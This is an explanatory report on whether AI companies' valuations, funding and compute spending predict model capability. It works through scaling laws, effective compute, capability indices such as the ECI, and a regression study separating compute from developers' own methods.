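# Whether investment and valuation track AI capability

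## What do people mean when they say that more money makes better AI?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The chips and the buildings that house them cost billions of dollars, and investors supply much of the money. A company's valuation, its budget and the capability of its models are only loosely connected, but because building models takes so much money, many people assume that the company with the highest valuation or the largest budget has the most capable models, or soon will.

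Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is approximately the logarithm of what its developer puts into training and running it. The main resources are data and the computation used to train the model (training compute) and to run it (inference compute). Altman added that a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains.

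Because the formula is logarithmic, multiplying resources by a given factor always adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. A company that outspends its rival two to one gets only about 30% of the gain that a tenfold advantage would bring (log 2 divided by log 10). Taken literally, the formula implies that a company can make steady progress by repeatedly multiplying its budget, but gains little from being only somewhat richer than a rival. The formula also has no term for the quality of the developer's methods.

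OpenAI has since applied this idea to its own business. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), described a loop in which compute leads to stronger models, stronger models to more customers, customers to revenue, and revenue to more compute. In April 2026 the company sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Most of the argument Kim reports, though, is about having enough capacity to serve customers rather than having a better model.

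Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has claimed nearly the opposite. In January 2026, she said the company had always had "a fraction" of its rivals' computing power and money but had usually had the strongest models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals* reports. The size of that fraction depends on the measure. PYMNTS puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $100 billion, one fourteenth of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion, but those commitments cover future years. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, nearly three quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 gigawatts (Quartz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, said on the Dwarkesh podcast in February 2026 that the company was buying an amount "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying" (Fortune, 2026).

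Anthropic also accepts that compute helps. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the company's founders believed early on that models keep improving as developers use more compute, and Daniela Amodei expects Anthropic to need more of it just to stay at the frontier (among the most capable models of the day). The two companies disagree mostly about how much it helps to have more money than competitors.

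### From a share price to a model

The assumption needs a chain to hold: valuation, funds, spending, compute, effective compute, model. Each link can break.

A **valuation** is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect of the company's future, and most of it is not money the company has. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI companies' finances, gives the example of a company that raises $1 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $10 billion. That figure includes the new money, so investors valued the company at about $9 billion beforehand. The company now has $1 billion more to spend, not $10 billion. If employees sell their existing shares to investors instead, the sale can set a record valuation without raising any money for the company.

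**Funds** do not determine **spending** either, because a company can borrow, spend its revenue, or leave money in the bank. Sometimes there is nothing to buy. When Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic had not signed up for $10 trillion of compute from mid-2027, his first answer, in podcast remarks that Fortune reported, was that nobody could produce that much.

Many comparisons of AI spending are misleading because they confuse capital expenditure with operating spending. Capital expenditure buys long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, while operating spending covers running costs such as salaries, electricity and rented computers. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their compute is therefore largely an operating cost, and the capital expenditure appears in the accounts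 of the companies they rent from. Google owns a vast number of chips, but Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of that computing power. Ranking laboratories by their parent companies' capital expenditure therefore partly measures spending on other businesses, such as search and cloud computing.

**Compute** has two meanings. One is an amount of work, which researchers count in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026). The other is capacity, or how much work a stock of chips could do per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit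 operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and actual performance can be lower.

A dollar buys some companies more computing capacity than others. Buyers of Nvidia's chips pay Nvidia's selling price, whereas Google, which designs its own chips, has paid manufacturing partners such as Broadcom. Chips may also sit uninstalled for some time after delivery. Once they are running, a developer has to divide them between answering users, experiments, and the final training run for the released model. Outsiders can rarely see this division, and Epoch AI had data on it for only three companies.

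The next link is where methods come in. Two developers can put the same number of FLOP into training and get models of different quality, because one has better data or a better training procedure. **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into an equation:

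C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F the FLOP used to train it, k the amount that compute adds, and b the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one set of methods at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. On that estimate, a company whose methods are one year out of date needs about six times the compute to match a company with current methods. The figure is uncertain, because estimates from the separate families ranged from no gain to a factor of 50.

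Even effective compute does not determine how capable the resulting model is. A developer may choose to build a small, cheap model instead of the most capable one it could. It may also train on the outputs of someone else's stronger model, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from compute that never appears in its own budget.

### How testers measure capability

Capability here means how well a model performs across many tasks, as measured by tests. A single test (a "benchmark") is a poor guide over time, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method is the one in Ho and Denain's paper, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

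score = σ(α(C − D))

D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2 and the model is half a unit above the difficulty, it scores σ(1), or 73%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. In the paper, these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if a chain of other models and tests connects them.

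The fit determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and scores can shift a little as new data come in.

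Altman's logarithmic relationship can be estimated in these units. The two anchor models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' raw units, so one raw unit is worth about 24 ECI points. With k at 0.168, ten times the training compute would add roughly nine points if methods stayed the same, and twice the compute would add just under three. Epoch AI's 90% uncertainty range for recent top models extends about three points either way, so if one company trained with twice the compute of another and equally good methods, the index would barely separate their models.

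Judging by the same table, Daniela Amodei's claim looks too strong. From the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to January 2026, Anthropic's models had the highest ECI for a total of about four months, split between two periods in 2024. But a single score leaves out differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Someone who mainly wanted code written could reasonably have ranked the companies differently.

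The other widely used composite is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a simpler weighted average with weights that people chose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. The company runs the tests under uniform conditions. Points on this index are not comparable with ECI points or between versions of the index. In June 2026, version 4.1 gave its largest weight, 20%, to an office-work test called GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but version 5.0.1 omits that test.

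In practice, both indices cover released models, with occasional exceptions for models available only to selected users. Artificial Analysis tests models through developers' customer interfaces, and Epoch AI needs either its own access or enough published results from others. If a developer holds back its best model for six months, its score will therefore lag its actual capability by six months.

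### Three claims that sound alike

"More money makes better AI" can mean at least three things.

1. A given developer's model gets better if that developer uses more compute.
2. At any one date, richer companies have better models than poorer ones.
3. Over the years, spending and capability rise together.

The first is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers can test by training models of different sizes with the same recipe. The regularities they find are called scaling laws. The first claim does not imply the second. Suppose company A trains with twice the compute of company B but uses methods a year older. At the estimated sixfold yearly gain from better methods, A has a third of B's effective compute, so its model is worse, even though the extra compute improved it.

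The third claim is plainly true but proves the least. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* noted in February 2026 that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and the best ECI score rose by about 30 points over the same period. But any two things that grow steadily will correlate. If spending follows the line x = a + gt, where t is time, and capability follows y = c + ht, then y is an exact straight-line function of x and their correlation is 1, regardless of what caused either to grow.

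OpenAI's own figures show how easily this misleads. Friar published the company's compute and annualised revenue for three years, and Epoch AI's scores give the best model each company had released by the end of each year:

| Year | OpenAI's compute (gigawatts) | OpenAI's annualised revenue | OpenAI's best ECI | Anthropic's best ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | 126.2 | 121.1 |
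| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | 142.7 | 134.3 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | over $20 billion | 155.1 | 150.0 |

The correlation between the logarithm of OpenAI's compute and OpenAI's best score is 0.995, but this supports Altman less than it seems to. The calendar year correlates with that score slightly better, at 0.997, and OpenAI's compute correlates with Anthropic's best score at 0.999, even though OpenAI's data centres did not train Claude.

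Compute may still have had an effect, but two trends rising together don't show whether it did. They could have risen together by coincidence, or through Friar's loop, in which better models also bring in the money for more compute. Methods improved during the same years as well, and Ho and colleagues name this overlap as a common obstacle to separating the effects of compute and methods. They addressed it by comparing models that share a recipe. Another approach is to compare different companies at the same date, which rules out the passage of time as an explanation for their differences.

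For that second kind of comparison the usual tool is Spearman's rank correlation, which asks only whether two orderings agree. One ranks the companies by money, ranks them again by capability, and takes the difference d between each company's two ranks. With n companies and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Take three invented companies:

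| Company | Valuation | ECI | Rank by valuation | Rank by ECI | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $800 billion | 158 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | $300 billion | 161 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | $20 billion | 150 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Ranks suit this question because valuations differ by factors of ten or more while index scores differ by a few points, and taking logarithms doesn't change the order. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps. A and B are three points apart, which is about the uncertainty on either side of a real score. If their true order were reversed, ρ would be 1.

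The small sample is the bigger problem. Three companies can be ranked in only six orders, and three of those give a ρ of 0.5 or higher, so chance alone would produce a result at least this good half the time. A perfect match would occur by chance one time in six with three companies and one time in 120 with five.

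## Does more training compute make a better model?

If a developer keeps its methods the same and trains with more compute, the model gets better. Researchers have tested this in scaling experiments, which compare models that differ only in size, data and compute. They can predict how much the model's loss will improve, but loss is a narrower measure than capability.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token. Loss measures how poorly it does this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average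 the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30. If it gave each a 50% chance, the loss would be 0.69.

### The law of 2020

The best-known early experiment came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the authors. Changing a model's shape, such as the number of layers, moved the loss by only a few per cent. What mattered was the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. When the team divided compute well between a bigger model and more data, the loss followed a power law:

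L = (K / F)^0.050

In the formula L = K × F^(−0.05), L is the loss, F is the training compute in FLOP, and K is a constant that cancels out when you compare two runs. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

The trend held while compute varied by a factor of 100 million, and the team saw no sign of it bending at the highest levels of compute. The small exponent makes it hard for a company to win by outspending a rival. A rival with half the compute and the same methods ends up with a loss only 3.5% higher.

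### The correction of 2022

Two years later a team at DeepMind found that developers had been dividing their compute badly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

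Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues got the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and correcting the parameter afterward takes about four more operations.

DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The equation gives

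L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing the model and the data in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each therefore grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16, and the equation gives

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86

Converted back into probabilities, the model's typical (geometric mean) chance for the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Carrying on in the same way shows how the returns diminish:

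| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before and reduces the loss by about 70% as much. Halving Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would take a million times the compute under the 2020 law. It is impossible under this law, because the loss cannot fall below 1.69.

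The same equation shows how much the split of compute between model size and training data matters. The 2020 paper recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. For ten times the compute, it called for about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, was closer to those proportions, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It took roughly as much compute as Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is higher, at 1.99. If DeepMind had kept Gopher's proportions, it would have needed about four times the compute to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104, although the uncertainty ranges for two such old models overlap heavily.

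Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the equation fitted them poorly with its published constants. With their revised constants, ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss in the worked example from 1.97 to 1.92, a gain of about 0.053 instead of 0.072. Their results still supported the advice to grow model and data together.

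Developers have since deliberately moved away from that advice because a small model is cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. This took only about a fifth more compute than Chinchilla, and DeepMind's equation predicts a very slightly worse model. Llama's ECI score is 117, six points higher than Chinchilla's, though the ranges overlap here too. The equation has no term for the two years of improvements in data and training between the models.

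### What a lower loss is worth

A model can gain an ability that testers care about with a drop in loss that is easy to miss, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens have little to do with that ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it a 90% chance. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.61 to 0.11, but the loss over the whole text drops by only 0.0045, about a sixteenth of the gain from Chinchilla's first tenfold increase in the table.

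Long tasks also distort the relationship, because steady, modest improvement at each step looks like a sudden leap to anyone who scores only the finished task. If a task has 20 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

Loss can even fail completely to reflect a model's ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z.

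Averaging over many tasks smooths out much of this. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) fitted a straight line to models' average benchmark scores plotted against how tightly the models compress text, which is another way of expressing loss. So lower loss is a fair sign that a model will be better in general, but a poor guide to which new capabilities it will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

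### Why the laws do not rank companies

A scaling curve describes one set of methods and one kind of data, so a competitor using other methods has a different curve, which may be higher or lower. The 2020 paper notes that constants such as K have no fundamental meaning, because they depend even on how the team split text into tokens.

Comparing the loss scores of two companies' models doesn't solve this because, as Mowshowitz notes, different tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), training data and training procedures all give different scores. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that comparing laboratories would be difficult when he proposed loss as a shared measure. Larsen and colleagues think the problem is manageable because a third party could build a common test set.

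The scaling laws may understate the advantage of a larger compute budget. The equation that Ho and colleagues used adds compute and methods as separate terms, as if a new method were worth the same to every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many methods improve efficiency more as training compute grows. He illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might give a 1.1-fold gain in efficiency at 10^20 FLOP but a fourfold gain at 10^25. A company with a large budget would then gain more from the same published method than a company with a small one. Testing whether richer developers' models show this advantage in practice would take regressions across many companies' models rather than scaling experiments.

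### Compute spent after pretraining

Both scaling papers describe pretraining, but much of the progress since 2024 came from other methods. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. This uses compute because the model has to generate many attempts. Models trained heavily this way, called reasoning models, also write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more inference compute on each question.

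A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate each token. A model of Chinchilla's size therefore needs 7 × 10^13 FLOP for a 500-token answer and 7 × 10^15, a hundred times more, for 50,000 tokens of reasoning. About 84 million of the longer answers would use as much compute as Chinchilla's entire training. A developer can get better results from a trained model by having it reason for longer, but this takes extra compute for every question.

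OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, one of the first reasoning models, gave an idea of how much extra inference compute improves results. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's result to 83%, a real but again diminishing gain for 64 times the inference compute.

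Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's table lists the scores as 129 and 147. Llama models gained an estimated nine points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a developer relying on pretraining alone would have needed about a hundred times the compute to close even the smaller gap.

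OpenAI also scaled up pretraining. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a larger model without this kind of reasoning, which scored 138, eight points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The full version of o1 had already scored 143 in December. Larger-scale pretraining improved the score, but reasoning training had already improved it more.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much everything outside pretraining contributes to progress. He measured how fast the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, rose over time when the loss of their pretrained base models stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when he measured loss on code, web text or other material. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for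 the leading closed models, but if it does, about half of the progress isn't reflected in pretraining loss.

People disagree about how far post-training can improve a model without better pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. On that view, reinforcement learning would depend on the pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a company could fall behind in pretraining compute and still catch up.

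### The acceleration of 2024

Capability scores began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models arrived. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than over the two years before. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024.

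OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until September, so the April date is slightly early for them to explain the acceleration. But that date is imprecise, because it comes from fitting a bend to a few record-setting models, and a later analysis that starts the new period in September gives similar results. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds nine points, so a developer relying on that alone would have to increase its compute more than thirtyfold each year to match the 14-point annual gain.

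It is harder to say which part of the new approach caused the acceleration, because longer answers, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges. One possibility is that developers spent much more on inference, at a rate they could not sustain for long. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects that as the main explanation. Another possibility is that reinforcement learning improved the particular skills that developers trained for. Epoch AI's results hint at this, since the only one of its four measures that did not accelerate came from WeirdML V2. That test gives models five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

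The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the scores by developer and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not accelerate that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. This looks more like one company mastering a method before the other than a general increase in computing power, though it could also mean that Anthropic got the necessary compute a year later.

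### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a figure developers rarely disclose. It measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. The loss barely changed for years. Mowshowitz observes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while their ECI scores rose from 126 to 153.

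In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the start of that year.

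Steady growth in compute cannot produce a curve of that shape. Under both scaling laws, multiplying compute by the same factor every year reduces loss by less each year, so the line should flatten. Under the 2020 law, the yearly fall in loss is nearly proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, so if compute were the only cause, a fall seven times as steep would require raising the old growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI had previously doubled its pretraining compute each year, it would have had to start multiplying it by about 130 each year. With a floor on loss like Hoffmann's E, the figure would be even higher.

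That calculation depends heavily on how fast OpenAI was scaling before. If it had increased pretraining compute by only 30% a year, the multiplier is 1.3 to the seventh power, or about six, which is quite believable. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. In that account, compute matters a great deal, but improved methods also contribute. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the compute used for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates.

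The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and it changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Because the test text is code, a developer could also lower this loss by putting more code into its training data, without making the model better at everything else.

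In 2024, OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster while its pretraining loss hardly moved. In 2026, its loss began to improve faster without a matching change in its ECI scores. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a Swedish news site, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could account for this mismatch.

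## How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

Scaling experiments compare models that one team built using the same recipe. Models on the market differ in both recipe and compute, so either could explain a better score. To separate the two, researchers collect scores and compute figures for many models and fit a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor adds when the others stay fixed.

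Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how far compute explains the differences in performance among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" is their name for methods that one company has and its rivals lack. They concluded that compute explains 32% of the differences among all the models but 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things, but the frontier figure depends heavily on a guess about how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

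### The equation

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues rescaled them so that random guessing earns zero, then turned each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. Percentages flatten out near 0 and 100, whereas log-odds rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The fitted equation is

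log-odds = −21.1 + 0.789 × log10(FLOP) + period + developer + model

The team calculated each model's FLOP with the 6ND rule (six times parameters times training tokens). The last three terms divide up everything that compute doesn't account for:

- The period term has one value for each of three stretches of time, the first ending in September 2023 and the last beginning in July 2024. It captures improvements that spread through the whole field.
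- The developer term has one value for each of ten named developers, and one for each of three groups of other developers. This is the secret sauce, and it can include better data, better fine-tuning or a stronger model to learn from.
- The model term is whatever remains, such as a specialisation, a lucky experiment or a failed one.

The coefficient of 0.789 means that ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 90% to about 95%. The gain in log-odds is the same in both cases, but a leaderboard would show the first as 19 points and the second as 5.

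Dividing any of the other terms by 0.789 converts it into compute:

M = 10^(term / 0.789)

For each term in the equation, M is the number by which you would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement. The term for the last period is 0.692, so M is 7.5. Google's developer term is 0.627, so M is 6.2. If Google trained a model with 10^24 FLOP in late 2024, its effective compute would be 7.5 × 6.2 × 10^24, or about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against a small developer in the first period. The equation predicts a score of 30% for Google's model and 10% for a model that the small developer trained in the first period with the same 10^24 FLOP.

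### A third of the differences, most of the score

The 32% figure is a share of variance, which measures how widely the log-odds spread across the 809 models. The whole equation explains 53% of that variance, but its factors overlap, so the share assigned to each depends on the order in which they are added. OpenAI's models are large, for example, so some of the variance could be attributed to either the developer or compute. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. It attributes 32% of the total variance to compute and 14% to 18% to developers' own methods. Progress shared by the whole field explains little, and the remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the ten major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45%.

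Much of that unexplained 47% probably comes from how the sample was put together. Most of the models come from Hugging Face's public leaderboard for open-weight models, where hobbyists and small firms post their own versions of other people's models. The 770 leaderboard models with known training data are derived from only 211 base models. The team gave each adapted version its base model's token count, so several versions of one model have the same compute but different scores, and compute cannot explain those differences.

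The share of variance in capability that compute explains is a poor measure of how much any one model's capability depends on compute. Suppose a hundred developers each train a model with 10^24 FLOP. Compute explains none of the variance among these models, because it doesn't vary. Each model would still be far worse if its developer had used a thousandth of the compute.

For the frontier, the team used the equation to break down the score of a single top model. The top model was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, at 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 in the last, at 84.6%. In the equation, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the paper's abstract rounds to 80–90%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the research group behind the work, describes this performance as "explained by scale alone".

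That wording makes the percentage sound more definite than it is, because any such percentage depends on the amount of compute you start counting from. You can't start from zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity. The published coefficients reproduce the 77% and the 88% if you start at about 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Meta used for Llama 2. If you start at 10^22 FLOP, the same equation gives 52% and 81%.

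The change between the two models doesn't have this problem. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 the log-odds rose by 2.5, and the team divides the rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding. On these figures, compute accounts for more than the entire improvement. The −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than expected from its compute and OpenAI's usual efficiency, while Llama 2 did better than expected from its compute.

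### How far methods differ

Shared progress of 7.5-fold means a developer in the last period could match a first-period model with less than a seventh of the compute. The estimate had already reached that level in the middle period, which began in October 2023, and was no higher in the final nine months. One possible reason is that by then developers were putting their newest methods into reasoning models, which the team left out. On a second test, of difficult mathematics problems, shared progress was 11-fold.

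The differences between developers are larger. This table converts the published developer terms into compute, with small developers as the baseline of 1:

| Developer | Term (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
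| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest because of small models that did well for their size, so the ranking hardly shows who had the best models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the terms themselves. Taken at face value, OpenAI's standard error allows a compute factor anywhere from about 0.2 to 550, so the regression doesn't show whether OpenAI uses compute better or worse than a small developer does. The convincing evidence of secret sauce is mostly for companies that weren't leading.

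Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to get the same result. On the mathematics test, it would have needed 186 times as much.

With a spread that wide, more compute does not guarantee a better model. If these deviations follow a bell curve and two equally efficient developers each train one model, the developer with twice the compute would have the better model about 63% of the time. With ten times the compute, that rises to about 87%. A company's flagship presumably varies less than this, since developers can discard failures and the 41-fold figure also covers specialised models. Even so, a twofold compute advantage is not much protection against a bad training run.

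The effect of better methods is clearest when models are compared at the same score. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro was Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. The team attributes this reduction about equally to shared progress and to Nvidia's own methods. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

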